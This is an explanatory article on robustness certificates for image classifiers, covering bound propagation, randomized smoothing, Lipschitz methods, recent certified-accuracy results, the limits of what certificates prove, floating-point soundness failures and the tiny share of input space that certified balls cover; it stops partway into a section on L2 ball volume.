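# Local robustness certificates: what they guarantee and how much of the input space they cover

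## Image classifiers, small perturbations and robustness certificates

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, gives the same answer for every image within a set distance of one chosen image. Research on certificates grew out of work by Battista Biggio and colleagues in 2013 and Christian Szegedy and colleagues in 2014, which showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an accurate classifier change its answer. Researchers then tried many ways to train classifiers to resist such changes, but stronger attacks defeated most of them. A certificate proves that no change up to the stated size will alter the answer, including changes that no attacker has tried.

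### Images as points, classifiers as regions

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour image has three brightness values at each pixel, for red, green and blue, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Much certification research uses CIFAR-10 for testing, a collection of images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The images fall into ten classes, such as aeroplane and frog, and 10,000 of them form the test set. Photographs from ImageNet, a far larger collection, usually enter a classifier at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Each image is therefore a point in a space of 3,072 or 150,528 dimensions, and the input space contains every possible combination of pixel values.

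A classifier is a function on that space. It computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. This divides the space into regions, separated by decision boundaries where the top two scores tie. An adversarial example is a point just across a boundary from an ordinary image, so the classifier assigns the two pictures different classes even though they look alike to a person. Such points take little computation to find. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the usual attacks as variants of gradient descent, the procedure that also trains the network. The attacker repeatedly adjusts the pixel values, rather than the network's weights, in the direction that most quickly changes the output.

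Small random changes to an image seldom alter a classifier's output, and a simplified example shows why. Suppose the score is a sum of 3,072 pixel values, each weighted +1 or −1. Changing one value by 8/255, which is eight steps on a 256-level brightness scale, moves the score by 0.03. Changing every value by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the score moves it by 96. If the directions are random instead, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by less than 2.

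### Norms, balls and certificates

Research on certificates mostly uses two norms to measure the size of a change to an image. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance, called the radius, of a centre. An L2 ball is round, while an L∞ ball is a cube because each value can change by up to the full radius independently of the others.

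The changes a radius allows depend heavily on the norm. An L2 radius of 0.5 on an ImageNet image allows one pixel value to change by half its range, or all 150,528 values to change by 0.0013 each, about a third of one brightness step. An L∞ radius of 8/255 allows every value to change by eight brightness steps at once. On a CIFAR-10 image, changing every value by that much gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.74.

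A classifier f is locally robust at an input x, for a given norm and radius ε, if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. A robustness certificate is a proof of this for one model, one input and one radius. The certified region is the set of inputs that the proof covers, usually the ball of radius ε around x. The proof does not show that the classification f(x) is correct.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a model can be robust without anyone being able to prove it. For example, in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a network on adversarial examples, and it withstood a standard set of strong attacks on 72.4% of CIFAR-10 test images at L∞ radius 2/255. Their proof software, given 1,000 seconds per image, certified none of the first ten images tested.

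Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a stated radius. It is a lower bound on the share that are both correctly classified and robust at that radius. At radius 0, it equals ordinary accuracy on unaltered test images. A certified accuracy figure is hard to interpret without its norm and radius.

### The linear case, worked in full

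For a linear classifier, computing the certificate takes a single division. Suppose each picture has just two pixels, x = (x₁, x₂), and the classifier answers "light" when the score w·x + b is positive and "dark" when it is negative. If w = (3, 4) and b = −3, the decision boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 3. The picture (0.8, 0.6) scores 2.4 + 2.4 − 3 = 1.8, so the classifier answers "light".

Now add a change δ. The new score is 1.8 + w·δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ cannot fall below −‖w‖ × ‖δ‖, and here ‖w‖ = √(3² + 4²) = 5. The score therefore stays positive as long as 5‖δ‖ is less than 1.8, that is, as long as the change is shorter than 0.36. In general the certified L2 radius is

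|w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

which is the distance from the point to the boundary. No larger radius would be true: a move of 0.36 straight towards the line ends at (0.584, 0.312), where the score is exactly zero.

The certified radius depends on the input as well as the model. Under the same classifier, the picture (0.4, 0.5) scores 0.2 and has a certified radius of 0.04, a ninth of the radius at (0.8, 0.6). For the L∞ norm, the score is divided by the sum of the absolute weights, 3 + 4 = 7, so the radius at (0.8, 0.6) drops to 0.257. The calculation for a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 would be the same, but with 3,072 terms instead of two.

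### Three ways to certify a neural network

Neural networks alternate linear steps with non-linear ones, most often the ReLU, which replaces a negative number with zero. Inside a ball, each ReLU may switch between passing its input on and blocking it, so the network can consist of a huge number of linear pieces. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of such networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the network grows. Practical methods either compute a safe radius that may be too small or search exactly and sometimes run out of time.

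Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, a range containing every value each neuron can take for inputs in the ball. Suppose x₁ lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and x₂ between 0.5 and 0.7. One neuron adds them, giving a range of 1.2 to 1.6, and another subtracts x₂ from x₁, giving 0 to 0.4. If the next layer subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's, interval arithmetic gives 0.8 to 1.6. The true result is 2x₂, which lies between 1.0 and 1.4. The computed range is too wide because interval arithmetic doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same inputs. If the lower bound on the winning class's final score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score, the prediction is certified for the whole ball. Otherwise, some input in the ball may change the prediction, or the bounds may be too loose to prove that none does.

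Better verifiers track linear expressions instead of bare ranges, and split cases they cannot decide. For example, they might treat a given ReLU first as passing its input and then as blocking it, and bound each case more tightly. This search, called branch and bound, continues until the verifier proves every piece, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. The tool α,β-CROWN, which combines these techniques, placed first among thirteen entries in the field's annual competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and deducts 150 for a wrong result. Ladner and colleagues also note that many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, whereas the network runs on rounded ones, so results very near a boundary may be unreliable.

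Randomized smoothing replaces the classifier with one that is easier to certify. Given an image, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the original network on the noisy copy, repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. Let p be the probability of that answer on a noisy copy. If p is above 1/2, the smoothed answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

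σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a bell curve has a share p of its mass behind it. With σ = 0.5, a probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and 0.99 gives 1.16. The linear case explains the formula. Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. For a given p, the arrangement that loses its majority soonest is a flat boundary square to the direction of travel, and a flat boundary with a share p of the cloud on the near side stands exactly σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no other arrangement is worse.

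Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certifier estimates a lower bound from samples, and the certificate holds with high probability instead of certainty. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) uses 99.9% confidence and 10,000 or 100,000 noisy copies per image. Sampling also limits the certified radius. At that confidence, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ even if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of over 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 copies each. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) eases that trade-off with a second smoothed model that picks σ for each image, which takes about 60% more computation. Many recent systems also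 put a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, in front of the classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) fine-tunes a system of this kind.

Lipschitz methods limit how fast the scores can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance. For a classifier with several classes, the certified L2 radius is the gap between the two highest scores divided by L√2. The factor √2 accounts for the top score falling while the second rises. With L = 1, a gap of 0.2 is just enough for a radius of 36/255, a standard test radius. For the single-score linear classifier above, L is ‖w‖, and dividing the score by L gives back the distance to the line. Computing the certificate takes one run of the network, and the result is deterministic.

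A useful L is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid bound, but often one too large to be useful. For example, ten layers that each at most double distances give a bound of 1,024, even if the whole network never stretches a distance by nearly that much. Designers therefore build networks from layers whose constant is at most 1, often using orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design to two billion parameters. Standard attention layers, the core of the transformer networks behind most large AI models, have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

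### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table gives some of the strongest recent results for each method. The L∞ rows come from bound propagation on networks trained to be easier to verify.

| Images | Norm and radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Method and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | 65.1% | 79.2% | Bound propagation, Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 35.8% | 53.7% | Bound propagation, Melis and colleagues |
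| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 (0.14) | 81.7% | 92.7% | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 (0.42) | 55.8% | 92.7% | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 61.4% | 83.6% | Smoothing, Lei and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.0 | 39.2% | 83.6% | Smoothing, Lei and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 (0.14) | 41.2% | 57.0% | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues |
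| ImageNet | L2, 0.5 | 64.0% | 77.4% | Smoothing, Lei and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 51.2% | 77.4% | Smoothing, Lei and colleagues |

Figures for different norms can't be compared directly. The 81.7% is for an L2 radius of 36/255, and the largest cube that fits inside that L2 ball has an L∞ radius of only 0.65/255, far below the L∞ radius of 8/255 used for the 35.8%. If every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image may change at once, the L2 certificate allows each to change by less than one brightness step.

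In the L2 norm, smoothing leads by a wide margin on ImageNet, with 51.2% against 22.4% at radius 1.0, but its guarantee is probabilistic and requires thousands of network runs for each image. The methods are closer on CIFAR-10. Lei and colleagues fine-tune a separate model for each noise level, and the model with the least noise, σ = 0.25, cannot certify any image at radius 1.0. The two smoothing figures for each dataset, 83.6% and 39.2% on CIFAR-10 and 77.4% and 51.2% on ImageNet, therefore may not describe the same model. They also run certification on only 500 test images, which leaves a standard error of about two percentage points, so small differences between smoothing papers are weak evidence that one method is better.

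Progress in the L∞ norm is slower than the steady supply of new training methods suggests. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned the older techniques and found that performance at the larger radius, 8/255, had stalled. After retuning, plain interval training, a method from the late 2010s, reached 35.35%, half a point below the 2026 result in the table. The highest score at that radius, 40.4%, comes from SortNet, a specialised Lipschitz network from 2022 with an ordinary accuracy of 54.8%. Radii are smaller for larger images. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) applies L∞ certified training to a downscaled version of ImageNet at a radius of 1/255.

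Even these scores may overstate how well the methods perform. Kaulen and colleagues found that researchers in certified training commonly tune their settings on the test set. When Kaulen's team instead set aside a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images for tuning and used the test set only at the end, the combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy were worse at 2/255 for every method they tried, and almost always worse at 8/255.

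## What a certificate proves about the model's answer

A robustness certificate describes how a model's answers at neighbouring inputs compare, without using the image's true label. Certified accuracy does use true labels, so readers may wrongly conclude from figures like those in the table above that a certificate proves an answer right.

### The statement and three stronger claims

A certificate for a model f, an input x and a radius r proves that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r. A retrained model or a different image needs a new proof. A certificate at radius 0.5 proves nothing about inputs at distance 0.6 from x.

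Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, call a radius sound if the model gives the same answer for every input in the ball, and complete if every larger ball contains an input with a different answer. The formula for a linear classifier gives a radius that is both, whereas bound propagation is designed only to give a sound one.

It is easy to read more into the statement than it contains. Let O(x) stand for the true answer, meaning the one that people looking at the image would agree on. Three claims go beyond the certificate:

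- The model is right at the centre: f(x) = O(x).
- The model is right throughout the ball: f(x′) = O(x′) for every x′ within r of x.
- Nobody has tampered with x.

Someone has to supply the true label to show that the model is right at the centre. Being right throughout the ball also requires the true answer to stay the same across the ball, which depends on the images rather than the model. A certificate can't prove whether x was tampered with, because the same pixel values have the same certificate whether a camera or an attacker produced them.

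The terminology varies between papers. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) calls a classifier robust at x if its answer is constant in the ball, and astute if that answer is also the correct label of x. This definition applies the label of x to the whole ball, so an astute classifier is right throughout the ball only if every image in it has that label. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) includes the correct label in its definition of "certifiably robust", so the phrase there means what the first paper calls astute.

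### A classifier that always gives the same answer

A classifier that answers "frog" to every input has a certificate for every image, at every radius and in every norm, because its answer never changes. It is useless for telling images apart. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, use it as the extreme case of robustness.

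Certification methods correctly rate the constant classifier as perfectly robust, since its Lipschitz constant is zero. Under randomized smoothing, every noisy copy of an input gets the same answer, so the probability p of the top class is 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that their certified radius grows without limit as p approaches 1. Cullen and colleagues describe a noisier version that returns its favoured class with probability 0.75 at every input. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives it a radius of 0.34 everywhere.

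The share of images with a certificate is thus a poor measure of a classifier, and certified accuracy is a better one. Each CIFAR-10 class supplies 1,000 of the 10,000 test images, so the "frog" classifier has a certified accuracy of 10% at every radius, far below the 61.4% that Lei and colleagues reached at an L2 radius of 0.5. At very large radii, however, 10% would be higher than the certified accuracy of most trained networks.

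### Certificates for wrong answers

Classifiers that do distinguish between images also have certificates for wrong answers. Cullen and colleagues state this as a theorem: a certificate of a given size may belong to a correct or an incorrect classification, so its existence does not show whether anyone has attacked the input. The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, which does not include the true label.

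Researchers often present the certified radius as a safe distance to the nearest adversarial example. Cullen and colleagues criticize this description and prefer "nearest class changing example". The nearest input with a different answer may be an adversarial example if the classifier is right about x. But if an attacker has already pushed x across a decision boundary, that input may be an ordinary image that the classifier gets right.

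For example, the two-pixel classifier from the previous section gives the picture (0.2, 0.3) a score of −1.2, so it answers "dark", with a certified L2 radius of 0.24. Suppose an attacker adds (0.3, 0.4), a change of length 0.5, and people still see a dark picture. The new picture, (0.5, 0.7), scores 1.3, so the classifier wrongly answers "light", with a certified radius of 0.26. Both certificates are valid, and the wrong answer has a slightly larger certified radius.

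The certificate does limit what the attacker can have achieved. If someone produced x by altering an original image by less than the certified radius r, the original lies inside the certified ball around x, so the model gives both images the same answer. That answer may be wrong, but the alteration did not cause the error. In the example, the alteration of 0.5 was larger than the certified radius of 0.26, so this guarantee does not apply.

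Certified wrong answers are common even when nobody attacks the model. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports the share of test images that have a certificate separately from the share that are both certified and correctly classified. The table gives the results for five image classifiers with Lipschitz certificates, and its last column is calculated from the two before it. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, Fashion MNIST has pictures of clothing in the same format, and EMNIST adds handwritten letters.

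| Test images | L2 radius | Accuracy | Certified | Certified and correct | Share of certificates on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 95.4% | 0.4% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 83.7% | 79.5% | 4.9% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 83.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% | 8.4% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 83.1% | 86.2% | 75.4% | 12.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 46.1% | 36.0% | 22.1% |

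On the 62-class EMNIST task, more images have certificates than the model classifies correctly, so some certificates must be for wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, more than a fifth of the certificates were for wrong answers.

A certificate is still evidence that the model's answer is correct on images like these. The CIFAR-10 model is right on 78% of the images with certificates and on only 40% of those without. Images far from a decision boundary tend to be easier. Cullen and colleagues accept that adversarial examples may often have smaller certificates, since they tend to lie near boundaries, but stress that no theorem guarantees this. On ImageNet, an attacker can make changes too slight for a person to notice that lead a certified classifier to give a wrong answer with a larger certified radius than the original image had. A large radius is therefore weak protection against an attacker who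 is trying to produce a wrong answer with a large radius.

On a labelled test set, certified accuracy deals with this problem by excluding every wrong answer, even one that has a certificate. The CIFAR-10 model in the table therefore gets credit for 36.0% of images rather than 46.1%.

When a classifier is used on a new image, the correct label is unknown, and the system has only an answer and a radius. Cullen and colleagues observe that researchers can call the certified radius a distance to the nearest adversarial example because they assume knowledge of the true class. For a new image, the test results support only a statistical estimate, such as the 78% above. The estimate is reliable if new images resemble the test images and nobody has chosen them to mislead the model, but the certificate proves neither condition.

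### When the true answer changes inside the ball

A certificate proves that the model gives every image in the ball the same label, f(x), that it gives the centre x. If f(x) is known to be the correct label for x, the model is therefore right about every image in the ball that belongs to the same class as x and wrong about any that belongs to another class.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, make the condition precise. For each image x, they define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that turns it into a recognisable member of another class. If a model classifies x correctly and its certified radius is below ε*(x), the ball contains no recognisable member of another class that the model could mistake for the original class. If the radius is above ε*(x), the ball contains an image whose true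 class has changed while the model's answer has not. They call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example. An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's answer while the true class stays the same.

Jacobsen and colleagues give the example of an MNIST classifier that first replaces every pixel value below 0.5 with 0 and every other value with 1. This loses little accuracy because MNIST digits consist almost entirely of pixels near 0 (black) or 1 (white). Changes of nearly 0.5 to every pixel then have no effect on the classifier's output for most digits. But an attacker can start from an image of a 1 and raise background pixels to 0.49 along the strokes that would complete a 4. A person sees a grey and white 4, while the network receives the same thresholded image of a 1 as before.

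They also show the effect in a problem where the true answer is exactly defined. Points lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to identify which sphere a point is on. Their classifier measures the distance from the centre using only 490 of the coordinates. It is nearly perfect on random test points because the ten missing coordinates usually contribute little to the distance. But scaling up those ten coordinates can move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's output. For a typical point, this requires a change of length about 0.7.

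#### The MNIST experiment

Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier that another team had trained and certified in 2019. Its certified accuracy on MNIST was 87% at an L∞ radius of 0.4. They looked for images within that radius of a test digit whose true label differed from the original's. Their automated method took a test digit and searched for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then moved the test digit towards that image as far as the radius permitted. The method produced 100 images at radius 0.4. One of the researchers also made 50 images by hand in an editor that enforced the limit on each pixel.

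Forty people then labelled the digits. Each saw 100 images, half of them unaltered. On 98 of 100 unaltered digits, every labeller gave the same answer. The automated changes at radius 0.4 changed people's labels in 37% of cases. For 88% of the handmade images, at least 70% of the labellers chose the same new digit.

On the 100 automated images, the certified model's answers matched the original test labels 96% of the time but the new human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, its answers matched the human labels 12% of the time, about the rate of guessing among ten digits. The certificates were mathematically correct, but they guaranteed that the model's answer would stay the same, and in many of these images the correct answer had changed.

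The agreement rates depend mainly on how often the altered images changed the label people gave. People gave a new label to 37% of the automated images, and the model agreed with them on the other 63%. The 12% figure comes from images that a person designed to break the model, so it does not estimate how often the model would be wrong on random images in the ball. It does show that label-changing images lie within 0.4 of most MNIST digits.

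There is less evidence that robustness training makes a model do worse than an ordinary model on such images. At radius 0.3, Tramèr and colleagues found that an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the images whose label had changed, against 0% for a network trained on adversarial examples. But only 21 of the 100 automated images at that radius had changed label, and in an earlier paper by Jacobsen's group, the undefended network also scored 0% on images of this kind. Tramèr and colleagues did find an effect in the same direction across several networks, and training at radius 0.2 was enough to make them more vulnerable to label changes at 0.3 and above.

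#### Which radii are too large

At an L∞ radius of 0.4, a black pixel may rise to 0.4 and a white one may fall to 0.6. These changes can almost erase the digit and draw another in grey. At a radius of 0.5, the ball around every image contains the uniform grey image whose pixels all equal 0.5, because every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of that value. A classifier must give every certified image the same answer as that grey image, so it can have certificates for at most one class. No classifier can therefore have a higher certified accuracy at this radius than one that always predicts the most common class.

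Photographs reach this point at smaller radii, though still larger than most of those in current certificates. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier findings that, in the L∞ norm, changes of 25/255 could reliably mislead people labelling CIFAR-10 images and changes of 32/255 could blend one CIFAR-10 class into another. On ImageNet, 16/255 was enough to make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. The certificates in the previous section use 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on downscaled ImageNet.

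In the L2 norm, the gap on ImageNet is wider. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of norm 19, while a random change of the same norm was imperceptible. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that people's judgments are stable under random changes of norm up to about 30, but that changes designed using robustly trained networks can alter the category people see within that limit. Spread evenly over an ImageNet image of the usual size, a norm of 30 changes each value by about 20 brightness steps. Cohen and colleagues list ImageNet results only up to an L2 radius of 3, where certified accuracy is 12%.

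These thresholds are not safe limits for every image. A small L2 change is enough to cover a small object. If an object occupies 5 by 5 pixels, shifting all its colour values by 0.5 has a norm of 4.3, whatever the size of the photograph. Jacobsen and colleagues also found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, which makes a single radius for a whole dataset hard to justify. Yang and colleagues report that images of different classes in standard datasets are further apart than the usual radii, but they measured only the images in those datasets, and an attacker can make new ones.

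Some CIFAR-10 attacks produce images with no clear right answer. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined the 2,629 attacked test images that its best model got wrong. The researchers used judgments from three people and GPT-4 to class 727 of them as invalid, because the attack had hidden the labelled object or introduced something that looked like another class. They estimated that people would classify about 90% of all 10,000 attacked images correctly, assuming people made no errors on the images the model got right. If so, a model that kept its original answer on every attacked image would sometimes give an answer that people no longer accept.

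For most certified photographs, excessive invariance therefore limits how far radii can grow but is not a problem at current radii. On MNIST, it is already a problem at radii of 0.3 or 0.4, where a model with higher certified accuracy can be worse at recognizing digits.

Robustness around natural images also does little to ensure that a model classifies the rest of the input space as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied uncertified ImageNet classifiers trained to resist attacks at an L∞ radius of 4/255. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each model matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another model, whereas the majority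 choice among the other participants matched a given person's choice at least 85% of the time.

The near-chance scores are partly a product of the design. When two models choose differently between two options, exactly one of them matches each person, so their average agreement with people must be 50%. The informative result comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

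### Rounding errors

Networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits, so a proof about exact real numbers may not hold for them. In single precision, adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴, because the exact sum needs one more digit than the format can hold. Subtracting 2²⁴ then leaves 0 instead of 1. Murray distinguishes the effect of these rounding errors on the certifier's own calculation from their effect on the network's execution.

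An error in the certifier's calculation can make the reported radius too large. Jin and colleagues showed this for linear classifiers, where the formula for the distance to the boundary is mathematically exact. They searched the floating-point numbers just inside the computed radius for a point where the model gave a different answer. With distances measured by standard software, the search succeeded on more than half of the inputs to randomly generated linear classifiers and on up to 15% for an MNIST network. When the researchers also ruled out rounding errors in measuring the distance, the success rates fell but stayed above zero.

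Many of these violations are tiny, some around the thirteenth decimal place. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not always work, because the error depends on the data and the number of operations. Jin and colleagues constructed cases where even a margin of 0.1 was too small. They instead use interval arithmetic that always rounds outwards, so the lower end of the computed range is a safe radius.

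Randomized smoothing has a different weakness, which is that rounding can make its certificates false. Voráček and Hein built a one-pixel classifier that checks whether its input could be the rounded sum of 210/255 and some noise value. It subtracts 210/255, adds it back and tests whether the result equals the original number. The test always succeeds for noisy copies of 210/255, but only 46% of the time for noisy copies of 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the standard bound on p certifies a radius of 1.9 around 210/255, and a simpler, more cautious bound certifies 1.26. Both certificates are false, because the pixel value 0 is only 0.82 away and gets a different answer. The smoothing theorem assumes that noisy copies of nearby images overlap heavily, but rounding leaves traces in the last digits that a classifier can use to tell them apart.

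The same trick works on whole images. Voráček and Hein proved that a classifier could have 100% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, sorted into two groups, even though each image had an adversarial example within distance 1. For the ordinary classifiers they tested, however, their corrected version of smoothing gave nearly the same certificates as the standard version, with negligible extra computation.

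Murray examined errors in the network's execution and found a similar contrast between ordinary and manipulated networks. The certifier in these tests was formally proven correct and used exact fractions, so it made no rounding errors of its own. On three normally trained models, false certificates existed only at L2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, a search among images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values found no false certificates.

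Murray then added very large constants inside the MNIST network and subtracted their effect at the output. In exact arithmetic the additions almost cancel and the certificates stay the same, but in floating point they make the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered network kept 98.33% accuracy and 9,549 certificates at radius 0.3, but the search refuted 24 of them. For an altered CIFAR-10 network, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. The search can miss cases, so these figures are lower bounds. Rounding is therefore a serious concern for someone who received the network from a party with a reason to cheat, though a minor one for someone who trained it normally.

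A certificate that accounts for one kind of arithmetic may still fail on another machine. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the real-number function, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as it runs. A long sum can depend on the precision and order of the additions, and the order can change with the processor, software library or number of images processed at once. The researchers planted backdoors that respond to these differences, and one of their MNIST networks had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% in 32-bit.

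Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers in ten configurations, including a close relative of the competition winner α,β-CROWN. Every configuration missed the backdoor triggered by precision and the hardest of the three backdoors triggered by the order of addition. The precision backdoor did activate, but the hardest order-of-addition backdoor did not activate in any of the eight environments they tried, so missing it shows a gap in the proofs rather than an observed change in behaviour. They expect that a practically sound verifier will need strong assumptions about the machine, such as a fixed order of operations that the verifier follows exactly.

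Some verifiers already account for floating-point execution. Murray's method bounds how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the ball and requires the winning margin to exceed that bound too. This lowers the share of images both certified and correct only slightly on MNIST, from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10 the share falls from 35.95% to 16.96%, though measuring the network in higher precision raises it to 27.52%. The guarantee assumes standard rounding rules.

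Verifiers can also check the program code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems. Without an added model of the mathematical library, the verifier ESBMC solved 162 problems correctly and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC solved 371 correctly and gave 121 wrong verdicts.

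### The failure probability of smoothing

Smoothing certificates would be uncertain even with perfect arithmetic, because the certifier estimates p from samples. In the usual procedure, which Voráček and Hein follow, the lower bound on p exceeds the true value with probability at most 0.001. Using this lower bound reduces the certified radius only slightly. If 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer and σ is 0.5, the lower bound gives a radius of 1.15, compared with 1.16 if p were exactly 0.99.

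The probability of 0.001 applies to each certificate separately and refers to the random draws of noise. Across 10,000 images, as many as ten overestimates of p would be normal. A certificate can still be true when p is overestimated, because the formula assumes the least favourable arrangement of answers around the image and the real one may be better. The chance that the model's answer is wrong is a separate quantity and can be hundreds of times higher than 0.001. The calculation also assumes that the base classifier treats each noisy copy independently. Voráček and Hein point out that a program that changed its answer after its first million calls could obtain false certificates.

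If the lower bound on p is 1/2 or less, the procedure abstains and gives no radius. *Robust Privacy* (2026) explicitly counts these cases in its classification experiment because leaving them out would overstate the guarantee.

The certificate also describes an ideal smoothed classifier that uses exact probabilities. A running system takes a vote over a limited number of noisy copies of the input, so chance affects both its prediction and its certificate. Cohen and colleagues give separate sampling procedures for prediction and certification, and the user can lower the failure rate of each by drawing more samples. In the worst case, p falls to just over 1/2 near the edge of the certified ball. The ideal classifier still gives the same answer there, but the vote may be too close for the running system to return any answer.

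## The share of the input space that certified balls cover

Certifying a whole test set covers one ball around each image. For images of any useful size, these balls together fill an extremely small share of the input space. Some researchers object that volume is the wrong measure of coverage, but the calculation itself is short and not in dispute.

### Small cubes inside a large one

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the input space for images with d pixel values is a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and a volume of 1. An L∞ ball of radius ε is a smaller cube with sides of length 2ε, so its share of the input space is at most (2ε)^d. The share is smaller if part of the ball lies outside the space. For example, a completely black pixel can only get brighter, so its permitted range is ε wide instead of 2ε.

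For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, each side is 16/255, or 0.063. Raising this to the power 3,072 gives

log₁₀ of the share = 3,072 × log₁₀(16/255) = 3,072 × (−1.2024) = −3,694.

One certified ball therefore covers at most about 10^-3694 of the input space. If all 10,000 test images had certificates at this radius and no two balls overlapped, they would cover about 10^-3690 of it. A trillion such balls would cover about 10^-3682.

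Better certified accuracy barely affects these figures. The strongest bound-propagation result in the first section's table certifies 35.8% of the test images at this radius, and raising that to 100% would multiply the total share by less than three. Larger radii can't make the coverage substantial either, because 10,000 balls would each need a radius of at least 0.498 to cover half the cube. That is almost 0.5, the radius at which only one class can have certificates, as the previous section explained.

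Counting stored images, which have 256 brightness levels rather than a continuous range, gives much the same answer. The ball allows at most 17 levels for each value, so its share is at most (17/256)^3072, or about 10^-3618. It still contains up to 10^3780 different images close to the image at its center.

For an ImageNet input at a radius of 4/255, the side is 8/255 and the exponent is 150,528 × (−1.5035), so the share is about 10^-226,311.

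### Why round balls are smaller still

The volume of an L2 ball of radius R in d dimensions is

π^(d/2) R^d / Γ(d/2 + 1).

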